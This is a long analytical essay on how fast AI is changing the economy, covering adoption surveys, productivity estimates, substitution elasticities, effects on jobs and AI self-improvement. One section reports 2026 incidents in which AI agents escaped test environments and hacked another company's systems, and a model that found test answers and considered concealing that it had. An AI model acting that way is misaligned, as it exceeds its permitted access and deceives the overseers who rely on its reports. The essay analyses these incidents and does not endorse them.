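The two authors therefore make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than either enthusiasts or critics expect. The relevant feature of large organisations here is that they act on simplified pictures, which gives power to whoever chooses or exploits the simplification. AI models clearly simplify too, but they may do it better than a bureaucracy in some ways and worse in others. A model can read an applicant's whole letter, so it may lose less information than a form with a few boxes. But a good official can rethink what a rule is for when a strange case comes up, whereas a model may apply its training with misplaced confidence. Nobody can fully list what a language model ignores, either, whereas farmers could at least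 read the grain grades.

Farrell and Shalizi say they are not trying to predict the future, which makes their view as a whole hard to test. But the bet would lose if a government replaced most of its officials with AI, and its leaders' orders then took effect reliably while people with unusual cases did no worse than before.

### What the 2026 incidents say about agency

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their test environments in 2026, and that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company.

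Alexander considers OpenAI's case a textbook example of what *AI 2027* predicted, an agent pursuing success in a way its developers had not intended. He concedes that the agents were taking a hacking test and that OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, likewise thinks that real events now support once-theoretical arguments about losing control of AI.

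Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blames the company. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines conveniently makes OpenAI look powerful and blameless. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, similarly argues that describing AI in human terms when discussing such incidents misleads lawmakers.

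These readings mostly answer different questions. Poor engineering explains why the agents got out, but not why they tried. An ordinary machine would stay put even if nothing confined it. The agents were therefore actors in the limited sense that they found their own means to an end. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, just as a dog's decision to bite doesn't excuse its owner.

The incident is much weaker evidence for the species comparison. The agents were trying to do well on a test that people had given them, and there is no sign that they had a lasting aim of their own. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, cited in Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves from a "rogue AI" that has left its servers and is working to evade human control. The 2026 agents belong to the first kind. A case at Anthropic is more worrying in one respect. A model came across the answers to a test it was taking,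 and a tool that translates internal activity into text indicated that the model was considering how to hide what it had done.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept parts of both readings but treat the incidents mainly as a security problem. They admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise before a model's release. They also claim some support for their view, because the bad behaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This early exposure is reassuring only if detection improves as fast as the agents do, and Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Later incidents will support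 Kapoor and Narayanan's view if companies' own monitors catch them early, and Alexander's if outsiders keep discovering them by chance.

The incidents also pose a problem for Farrell and his co-authors, because a market price or a library catalogue cannot find an unplanned way to reach a goal. But they define agents partly by the ability to form new goals, which the 2026 systems did not clearly show, and they accept that future AI might have it. Even if it does, their predictions about power could still hold, because something can be both an agent and a social institution. A corporation, for example, pursues profits, signs contracts and can be sued, and it also gives some people power over others.

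## How quickly AI is being put to use

Firms should need decades to use AI well if it is like electricity, but perhaps only a few years if it is a workforce they can copy. Surveys already offer some evidence, but the figures people quote for AI use range from 5 to 75 percent because they measure different things. Someone who has asked a chatbot one question has used AI but may do little of her work with it. Even a heavy user may work for a firm that has changed none of its procedures.

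### How many people and firms use AI

Bick, Blandin and Deming ask employed Americans every quarter, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" In their *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share who said yes rose from 33 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which uses the same survey, puts the share at 40.5 percent in August 2026. About 3,500 workers answer each time, so chance alone should rarely produce a drop of nearly five points. But the workers come from a paid online panel, and a change in who took part could explain the drop. One quarter of data is too little to conclude that people are giving up AI.

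Surveys that ask broader questions find higher rates of AI use. Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees in February 2026 and found that half used AI in their role at least sometimes, according to TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*. Wham (2026), in *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, reports that 75 percent of American adults have used generative AI, up from 45 percent two years earlier. That figure comes from a technology trade association and includes people who use AI only at home.

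Estimates from surveys of firms vary even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data in which about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, where the figure was 69 percent. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks and counts every firm equally, while large firms are more likely to use AI. If an economy had 98 firms with 5 workers each and 2 firms with 1,000 each, and only the two large firms used AI, 2 percent of firms would have adopted it, but those firms would employ 80 percent of workers.

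### How much of the work involves AI

The quarterly survey also asks workers how long they use AI and how much time it saves them. The table combines the tracker's figures for August with earlier ones from the FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

| American workers | Second half of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
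| Used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | – |
| Share of all work hours that involve AI | 4.1% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| Share of all work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | 2.1% |

If users work as many hours as everyone else, the August figures mean they spent about 13 percent of their working time using AI, or about five hours in a 40-hour week. They estimated that each hour of use saved them about 24 minutes. Users may misjudge the time saved, and hours of use are becoming a poorer measure as agents improve. If a programmer spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all afternoon, only the ten minutes count as time using AI.

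Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which ones AI regularly helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70 percent. The economists call this "widespread but shallow". Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, reach the same conclusion from a survey of American executives.

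### How far firms have reorganised

Nobody measures reorganisation well, but the most direct evidence comes from Gallup's February survey. Only about one in ten employees at organisations adopting AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. At those organisations, 27 percent of employees reported highly disruptive changes in the past year, compared with 17 percent elsewhere. AI may not have caused this difference, since firms that were already changing may have been quicker to try it.

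*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users now spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate. This suggests that firms have not redesigned their work, since many people would then presumably be handing it to different colleagues, or to fewer of them.

The way firms pay for AI may also explain why they can adopt it without changing much. Patria.cz's *AI má jiný investiční cyklus, než předchozí technologie*, a Czech summary of research by Federal Reserve economists, reports that most firms rent AI by subscription. Extra capital per worker accounts for only about 15 percent of the near-term productivity gain that the surveyed firms attribute to AI. A firm can start a subscription in an afternoon and leave everything else as it was, as the mill owners did when they connected a motor to the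 old shafts.

### Computers and the internet at the same age

AI has spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) measures each technology's adoption from the release of its first mass-market version. The figures in the table cover use at home and at work.

| | Personal computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
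| Clock starts | IBM PC, August 1981 | Commercial traffic, April 1995 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Main source | Census Bureau survey, ages 18–64 | International Telecommunication Union, all ages | Online survey, ages 18–64 |
| Early adoption | 20% after three years | About 20% after two years | 39% after two years |
| Time to reach about 40% | 12 years | 5 years | 2 years |

At work, AI's early lead over the PC was small. Three years after the IBM PC went on sale, 25 percent of workers used a PC, according to The Decoder, while 28 percent used generative AI after about two years. Bick, Blandin and Deming judged in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC. The gap has since widened, and by the tracker's estimate AI reached about 44 percent of workers in a third of the time PCs took.

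This supports comparing AI with computing rather than electricity, and it fits Nicholas Crafts's finding that lags have become shorter. But the same adoption rate is weaker evidence of commitment for AI than it was for PCs. An employer who bought a PC in 1984 had spent a lot of money on it and had a strong reason to make it useful, whereas an employee can try a chatbot for free.

### What the national figures show

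A simple sum gives a sense of how much AI could have added to productivity so far:

addition to productivity growth ≈ rise in the share of hours that involve AI × gain in output in those hours.

Mint reports that the share of work hours spent using AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent by mid-2025, and that a review of real workplaces found average productivity gains of 15 to 30 percent. Multiplying the 1.6-point rise by those gains gives a productivity increase of about 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points. Over the longer period to mid-2026, the same calculation gives 0.2 to 0.4 points a year, well below the one point a year that electricity added in its best decade.

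Even this assumes that people use the time they save to produce more. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that Korean users of AI saved 3.8 percent of their working time but used it to work less intensely, so output didn't rise. This made them better off in a way that productivity statistics wouldn't show.

The official data are consistent with a small effect. In a November 2026 Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI has so far had little effect on national productivity, and that the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Their findings count against Erik Brynjolfsson's claim that the economy is entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI produces measurable gains. His estimate of 2.7 percent productivity growth in 2025 is also disputed, and Mint cites a figure of about 1.9 percent.

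Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, also cited by Mint in early 2026, found productivity gains close to zero after excluding the effect of investment, such as spending on data centres. But Realtid's *AI ökar tempot* quotes the bank's researchers as saying that today may resemble the mid-1990s, when a productivity boom had begun but became clear only in hindsight.

In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate how much the investment boom has added to American GDP. He estimates that by the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. About one percentage point of that went on imports, which don't count towards GDP, so the building boom alone raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. Together with the accompanying rise in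 share prices, it raised GDP by about 0.6 percent.

Imports greatly affect this kind of estimate. Furman had earlier attributed about 90 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025 to data centres and related investment, without subtracting imported chips. His new simulation deliberately leaves out any productivity gains from AI. He thinks these are beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The investment boom reflects what investors expect from AI and isn't evidence that AI already makes workers more productive.

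The best evidence on the other side comes from comparing industries. In *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, Keynes describes work by economists who compared each American industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT with its trend from 2015 to 2019. Growth had picked up most where workers reported saving the most time with AI. Innovative industries may have adopted AI first and grown faster for other reasons, but comparing each industry with its own past trend removes part of that problem.

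Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), however, sort industries by how much AI could affect them in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* and find fairly steady productivity trends in every group. The two results are compatible if what AI could do in an industry is a poor guide to how much people there use it.

### How revenue can soar while productivity barely moves

Carollo and colleagues also report that the companies making AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. This growth is consistent with small effects on national productivity because AI is still a small part of the economy, as electrical equipment once was. The economy produces about $34 trillion a year.

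Suppose American firms triple their spending on AI in a year, from $30 billion to $90 billion, and each extra dollar produces two dollars of extra output. National output would rise by $120 billion, or less than 0.4 percent. To add one percentage point to growth, each extra dollar would have to produce more than five dollars of extra output.

The real effect could be smaller. Some of the money comes from consumers or foreign customers, and some replaces spending on older software. A firm may also pay for subscriptions that its staff hardly use, or spend a year working out where AI helps. The AI supplier records the revenue at once, but the firm's productivity may fall before it rises, as in the J-curve.

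Revenue is still the strongest sign that AI's economic effects could grow quickly, because customers who keep paying presumably find the product worth the money. If spending in the example tripled again, to $270 billion, the same return would add about 1.1 percent to output in a single year. Fast revenue growth therefore supports the replacement view more than the productivity figures do, but only if the growth continues and the returns don't fall.

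### Why use lags behind ability

Researchers have scored thousands of tasks by how much AI could help with them. Bick and colleagues found that these scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the differences in AI use across occupations, depending on the score. One score implied that 54 percent of receptionists and information clerks would use AI, but fewer than 8 percent did. The same score implied that 20 percent of construction equipment operators would use it, but 61 percent did. Clerks often have to follow set procedures and protect confidential data, while workers in occupations with unexpectedly high use tend to have more freedom in how they do their jobs.

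Estimates of AI use in medicine depend heavily on the question asked. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, only 4 percent of people whose jobs involved evaluating patients' conditions or treatments regularly used AI for that task, far below the 76 percent reported for doctors in the study that *AI 2027* cites. The 4 percent figure covers more than doctors, but it also counts only regular use.

Much of the variation in whether workers use AI for a task comes from the worker. The task alone explains about 11 percent of it, while the task and the worker together explain 44 percent. People also seem to carry the habit from one task to another. Bick and colleagues estimate that when a worker's use of AI across other tasks rises by 10 percentage points, the chance of using it for a given task rises by 5 to 7 points. The researchers tried to separate learning from enthusiasm by predicting each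 worker's use from other people's use on the same tasks. If they are right, workers will use AI for more tasks even if models don't improve, which is a reason to expect faster adoption than the history of electricity suggests.

Firms that did not invest in AI in 2025 cited outdated technology, untrained staff, fears about the misuse of data, and uncertainty about what AI can do, according to Patria.cz's *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*.

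That uncertainty may be justified. Narayanan and Kapoor published a study with Stephan Rabanser in February 2026, *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, that separates how often an agent succeeds from how far a firm can depend on it. Narayanan's talk *What will be left for us to work on?* describes the 10 to 12 measures the researchers used, which they grouped into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether an agent that succeeds at a task once succeeds every time.
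- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when its environment changes slightly.
- Calibration is whether it can tell afterwards if it did the task correctly.
- Operational safety is whether people can recover from its failures, which they may not be able to do if it has deleted a company's database.

Two agents can each score 70 percent on a test but differ in reliability. One always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, so a firm can give it those and handle the rest itself. The other has a 30 percent chance of failing at any task, so it has less than a 3 percent chance of getting ten in a row right. Narayanan says that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two kinds of agent.

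The team used two benchmarks to test models that three leading AI companies had released over about 24 months. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. How much that gain matters depends on the starting level. An agent that goes from 90 to 95 percent reliability fails half as often, while one that goes from 60 to 65 percent fails only an eighth less often. Still, the result supports Narayanan's view that agents are less ready to work alone than their test scores suggest.

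AI companies have released more capable models since Narayanan presented these results in July 2026, but the most closely watched measure of newer models doesn't show whether they are more reliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. Soto and colleagues note that this length has been doubling every several months. Most businesses need a much higher success rate. If a model is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, one that completes eight-hour tasks half the time can complete only tasks of about seven minutes with 99 percent reliability. Reaching 99 percent on eight-hour tasks would take about six more doublings, or three years at one every six months. Narayanan's results suggest that reliability may not improve that fast.

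### Decades, or the start of a steep rise?

Both the electricity view and the replacement view predict the small effects seen so far. The table compares a steady path, on which the share of work hours involving AI keeps rising by 1.5 percentage points a year, with a steep path, on which each year's rise is double the previous year's. Both paths start from the figure for the second quarter of 2026 and assume that AI raises output by 20 percent in the hours when people use it.

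| Year to mid- | Steady: share of hours | Steady: added to productivity growth | Steep: share of hours | Steep: added to productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 0.3 points | 6% | 0.3 points |
| 2027 | 8% | 0.3 | 9% | 0.6 |
| 2028 | 9% | 0.3 | 15% | 1.2 |
| 2029 | 11% | 0.3 | 27% | 2.4 |
| 2030 | 12% | 0.3 | 51% | 4.8 |

In 2027 the two paths differ by only 0.3 points of productivity growth. Economists could not detect so small a difference, since their estimates for 2025 differ by 0.8 points. The surveys should be enough to tell the paths apart by mid-2028, when the share of hours would be 9 percent on one and 15 percent on the other. National productivity data should be enough a year later. The August 2026 figure of 5.3 percent is below both paths, so another fall or two would count against a steep rise. As agents do more work unattended, the share of hours saved will become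 the better figure to watch.

Gallup's question about whether AI has transformed work tests the electricity view more directly. If the share of respondents who strongly agree is still near one in ten in early 2028, Narayanan will have good reason to say that reorganisation has hardly begun. If it reaches a third, an estimate of "decades" will look much too slow. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in the industries most exposed to AI than in the rest, which would be stronger evidence than one good year for the whole economy.

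It's also possible that by 2029 people will use AI for a quarter of their working hours while productivity still grows at about its old rate. The more likely explanations would be that people were taking the gains as easier work, or that the tasks they still did themselves were limiting output, since slow adoption could not explain it.

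## Whether the work left to people keeps limiting output and keeps them employed

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, determines how much the tasks that AI cannot do will limit output. Slow tasks are weak links only if σ is below 1, because above 1 the economy can make up for them by doing more of the fast ones. σ also affects jobs by determining whether customers spend more on the work that AI makes cheap or on the work that people still do.

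### Estimates of σ

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets σ at 0.5, a value taken from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who relied on Anders Humlum's research on Danish firms. Humlum used records from 1995 to 2015 to see how firms changed their mix of production workers, technical workers such as engineers, and everyone else when relative wages changed. If σ is 0.5, a 10 percent rise in engineers' relative wages reduces their relative hours by about 5 percent. A firm may also pay its engineers more because the engineers have become more productive, which would distort the result, so Humlum relied on each firm's earlier wages and staffing. His estimate was 0.49, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.67.

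More economists have studied how easily capital replaces labour. Young (2025), in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*, estimates an elasticity of around 0.5 from 61 American industries between 1987 and 2021. A firm that buys more machines per worker may do so because machines easily replace workers, or because one of the two has become more productive. Data on prices and quantities alone can't separate these explanations, so Young assumes that unexpected changes in the productivity of different inputs are unrelated. He calls this assumption "heroic", but his estimate agrees with earlier work. Three quarters of the 3,186 estimates in a review he cites were below 1.

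Jones and Tonetti regard this figure as an upper limit on σ. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks that machines already do and also give them tasks that people used to do. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, but σ includes only the first, so they chose a value for σ as low as 0.3.

Other research puts the number well above 1. Burstein, Morales and Vogel (2019), in *Changes in Between-Group Inequality*, studied why American graduates' pay rose faster than other workers' pay between 1984 and 2003. They estimated an elasticity of 1.81 between occupations, with a 95 percent interval of 1.10 to 2.52, using a model of the whole economy with 30 occupations and data on which workers had computers in which jobs.

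Both results can be right. Humlum measured how a firm combines different kinds of work, while an estimate for the whole economy also reflects customers switching from one product to another. For example, even if a builder can't replace his electricians with software, a family can spend less on its house and more on computer games.

Estimates of the elasticity for computing and AI are closer to 1 or above it. Jerbashian's *On the Elasticity of Substitution between Labor and ICT and IP Capital* (2024) studied nine European countries from 1996 to 2020. It found that computing equipment and intellectual property together replace labour fairly easily, with an elasticity above 1, while traditional capital does not. Luduvice and Pinheiro's *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (2026) treats AI chips as a separate kind of capital. It estimates an elasticity of 0.89 between AI capital and a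 combination of skilled workers and equipment, which is just low enough for AI to still complement skilled work.

No one has measured σ for AI that can do most cognitive work, because no such AI existed during the periods studied. Luduvice and Pinheiro's data end in 2024, when they estimate AI had a weight of only about 2.4 percent in production. Humlum's estimate describes how firms responded to ordinary changes in wages, but they may respond quite differently when half of all office work becomes almost free.

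A single σ also hides large differences between jobs. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, argues that workers can replace one another more easily in occupations that need similar skills, and that AI tends to affect groups of such occupations together. A bookkeeper who loses her job to AI could most easily become a payroll clerk, but AI may have reduced the demand for payroll clerks too.

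### What changes between 0.5 and 1.5

In the earlier example, an economy spends half its money on design and half on construction. AI multiplies the amount of design, while the amount of construction stays the same.

| Design compared with today | Output if σ = 0.5 | Construction's share of spending | Output if σ = 1.5 | Construction's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 times today's | 67% | 1.44 times today's | 44% |
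| 10 times | 1.8 times | 91% | 3.9 times | 32% |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 99% | 22 times | 18% |

When AI only doubles the amount of design, the two economies are almost equally rich. When it multiplies design by 100, the economy with σ at 1.5 is 11 times as rich as the other. That economy could also produce some output with no construction at all, which makes no sense for a house but does for a whole economy, where people can buy other things.

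A higher σ reduces builders' share of income, but not their pay. With 100 times as much design, their total pay is about four times today's if σ is 0.5 and about eight times if σ is 1.5, because 18 percent of the much larger output is a bigger amount than 99 percent of the smaller one. This is only true while AI can't do construction. Designers are in a much weaker position, and their prospects depend on whether AI has taken over all of their work or only part of it.

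### Bank tellers, radiologists and translators

Three occupations come up repeatedly in arguments that AI will not destroy jobs, and Narayanan used all of them in his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*. One is the bank teller. Cash machines took over part of tellers' work, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. If each branch needs 12 tellers instead of 20, but the bank doubles its number of branches, it employs 24 tellers for every 20 it had before.

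But teller employment later fell, as customers began to bank online and on their phones. Tellers had kept the work that cash machines could not do, but customers with a banking app no longer had a reason to visit the branch. Someone who looked only at the years when branches were multiplying would have drawn the wrong conclusion about teller employment.

Radiology is better evidence for Narayanan. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists practically extinct within about five years. Their numbers have grown instead, and many have adopted AI enthusiastically. Narayanan thinks this is partly because hospitals order more scans when reading one is faster and cheaper. An ageing population also needs more scans, so the growth doesn't prove that cheaper readings increased demand. But radiology does show that AI can get good at a profession's best-known task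 long before it can do the whole job.

Translation is the hardest of the three to explain, because AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet employment has remained roughly stable. Narayanan points out that there is almost no limit to how much text people could translate, or into how many languages. If he is right, AI has probably done most of the additional translation, and people's share of the total has fallen. Employment could also stay stable while pay falls, because a translator who now corrects machine drafts at a lower rate still counts as employed.

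### Software engineering in 2026

Programmers have adopted AI agents faster than almost any other profession, and few laws restrict how they use them, so software engineering would be an obvious candidate if AI were going to replace a skilled profession soon. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) explain why this hasn't happened by dividing the job into three layers: deciding what to build, executing the design and the code, and delivering the product, which includes testing it, connecting it to other systems and answering for its failures. AI has greatly reduced the work of execution, but engineers still need to understand the code and the customer's business well enough to do the other two.

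Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases of finished software.

Narayanan estimated in his keynote that execution was perhaps a third of the work to begin with. If AI made that third instant and changed nothing else, engineers could finish at most

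1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5 times as many projects.

A gain of 30 percent is below this ceiling, as the three-layer account predicts. The study shows that writing code was not the main limit on releases. It does not show how much extra useful software people have received, because a release may contain a single fix or a hundred new features, and an agent can write far more code than a job needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the stronger claim that better AI will not overcome the remaining limits. They argue that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it to decide equally well, so people move on to harder decisions. They also argue that societies can choose, through law and shared norms, to keep people accountable for what software does.

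This explains why firms will need some engineers, but not why they will need as many as today. Narayanan's crane operator can lift alone what once took a large gang of labourers. The delivery layer also includes testing, where a program often either passes or fails, and Narayanan says that AI is much better at tasks whose results it can check.

Supervising agents currently takes a lot of time. In recorded sessions that developers volunteered to share, they kept only 44 percent of the agents' code in the version they saved. Code that people accepted without supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The volunteers may not be typical, but few companies would accept that rate in software that handles payments.

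Layoff announcements are poor evidence that AI has replaced anyone. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21 percent said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2 percent said they had done so because of AI already in use. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies whether AI contributed to their mass layoffs. By late May 2026 only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers, although companies may prefer not to admit it.

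Firms can also reduce their staff by not replacing people who leave, so total employment is more useful evidence than layoffs. A study by Federal Reserve economists, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, found that the number of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that effect had lasted from ChatGPT's release to mid-2026, there would be about a tenth fewer jobs than otherwise. The study doesn't count the self-employed, so some of the missing engineers may have started their own companies. Even so, AI seems so far to have reduced the demand for engineers, rather than increasing it as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest it might.

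### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence on AI and hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month until June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect, then divided the ranking into five groups.

The study found no sign of widespread job losses among workers as a whole. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at the firms it covered rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the most AI-exposed of five groups of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as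 fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers had no comparable gap.

Most of the gap comes from firms hiring fewer young people. The gap appears in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace knowledge from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, than knowledge gained through experience.

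AI may still not be the main cause. The gap shrinks when the economists account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic.

High interest rates, however, can't easily explain a gap that kept widening long after rates had peaked. Exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall is more than a correction of pandemic hiring. It also isn't obvious why interest rates or remote work would affect 23-year-olds so much more than 40-year-olds, mainly in jobs where AI automates tasks. AI therefore plausibly explains part of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

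Studies of other data have had varied results. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which firms that adopted AI increased their total employment, even in occupations that AI seemed likely to displace. Growing firms may be quicker to adopt AI, or may take business from firms that then employ fewer people. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed, and refer to a 2025 study of Danish workers by Humlum and Vestergaard. Carollo and colleagues review the American research and conclude that the effects on employment are small so far, with some impact on people early in their careers.

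If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, they could eventually tighten the limits on output. An engineer learns to judge other people's code partly by spending years writing her own. Companies that stop training juniors will have fewer people able to supervise AI in ten years, unless AI can do the supervising by then.

### When a cheaper service protects jobs

*Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) describes how machines take tasks away from people but also reduce costs, which raises output and the demand for the work that remains. Within a single occupation, this added demand sometimes outweighs the loss of tasks. This is often called Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient.

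The outcome depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose the only cost of a service is wages, AI takes over a share s of the work for nothing, and the price falls in line with the cost. Each unit of the service then needs 1 − s times as much labour as before, and employment changes by the factor

(1 − s)^(1 − ε),

where ε, the price elasticity of demand, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent.

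| Share of the work AI does | Employment if ε = 0.5 | Employment if ε = 1 | Employment if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 82% of today's | 100% | 122% |
| Half | 71% | 100% | 141% |
| 90 percent | 32% | 100% | 316% |
| All of it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Farming resembles the first column. People can only eat so much, so cheaper food did not create enough demand to keep farm workers employed. Narayanan and Kapoor put software in the last column, because people have always found new uses for programs as they got cheaper. A modern car, for example, contains about 100 million lines of code.

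Employment is zero in the bottom row of every column, because if AI does all of the work, engineers aren't needed however much software people want. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states both conditions for people to stay employed: demand must grow as the price falls, and human skills must remain a necessary part of the job. In the last column, employment triples by the time AI does 90 percent of the work, then falls to zero when AI does all of it. Years of growing employment therefore don't prove that an occupation is safe.

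The growth before that point may also be smaller than the table implies. With ε at 1.5, customers must buy about 32 times as much of the service when AI does 90 percent of the work. That might happen with software, but it is unlikely with haircuts or divorce services. AI also costs money to run, and a supplier with little competition may keep its price high. Employment would then fall even if customers would have bought far more at a lower price.

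This calculation helps reconcile the high and low estimates of σ. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism requires an elasticity above 1 for customers, who must readily switch their spending to software as it gets cheaper, and one below 1 within a software project, where more code must not make up for poor decisions or missing tests. Burstein and colleagues found a value above 1 between occupations in the whole economy, and Humlum found one below 1 within firms. This combination is best for engineers, since AI makes their product cheap without making them unnecessary. It would also let the economy grow faster than in a model with a single σ of 0.3 or 0.5, because people could shift their spending towards whatever AI had made cheap.

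### What would settle the matter

Researchers could soon test the three-layer account of software engineering. If execution was a third of the work and only execution is getting faster, the number of comparable projects each engineer finishes can't rise by more than about half. A much larger rise would mean AI was also speeding up decisions and delivery. Researchers would have to count features that customers use, because agents can easily produce more code and more releases.

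To measure σ for AI, economists need to follow spending within a trade as one part of the work becomes cheap. In law, for example, if drafting a contract costs almost nothing and clients spend a growing share of their legal budgets on negotiation and advice, σ within legal work is below 1. If clients instead buy so many more AI-drafted contracts that this share falls, σ is above 1. A firm that gave AI to randomly chosen teams would provide better evidence on jobs than a comparison of firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, because firms that choose to adopt it may differ from the rest in other ways.

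Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they will update their main results every month. If the employment gap for young workers closes while AI use keeps rising, something other than AI probably caused it. If the gap stays confined to people in their early twenties, AI is probably replacing what they learned at university but not what their older colleagues learned at work. A similar gap among people in their late thirties would be the clearest warning, because it would suggest that AI had started to do the part of the job that has so far kept experienced people employed.

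## Whether AI can speed up its own development

Unlike earlier technologies such as the generator, AI may be able to design better versions of itself, because most of the work of improving AI happens on a computer, where AI systems can do it. Each round of progress would then supply more and better researchers for the next. If this recursive self-improvement is strong enough, the pace of earlier technologies will be a poor guide to the pace of AI.

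### The research feedback equation

Economists often describe research with the equation

dA/dt = A^φ × S^λ

- A is the level of the technology, such as how much useful work an AI system gets out of one chip.
- dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- S is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) says how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many make progress twice as fast. Below 1, some of them duplicate each other's work.
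- φ (phi) says how past discoveries affect the next one. If φ is 1, a team of constant size keeps improving A by the same percentage every year. Below 1, ideas get harder to find, and the same team achieves a smaller percentage each year.

When people do the research, S grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, and that software which is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. S then rises in step with A, and A grows at a rate proportional to A^(λ+φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate increases as A rises whenever

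r = λ/(1 − φ) > 1.

The table works through two cases in which the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| | λ = 1, φ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, φ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 2 | 0.75 |
| Each doubling compared with the one before | 0.71 times as long | 1.15 times as long |
| Fifth doubling | 3 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | about 2 weeks | 42 months |
| Time for all ten (a thousandfold improvement) | 40 months | 20 years |

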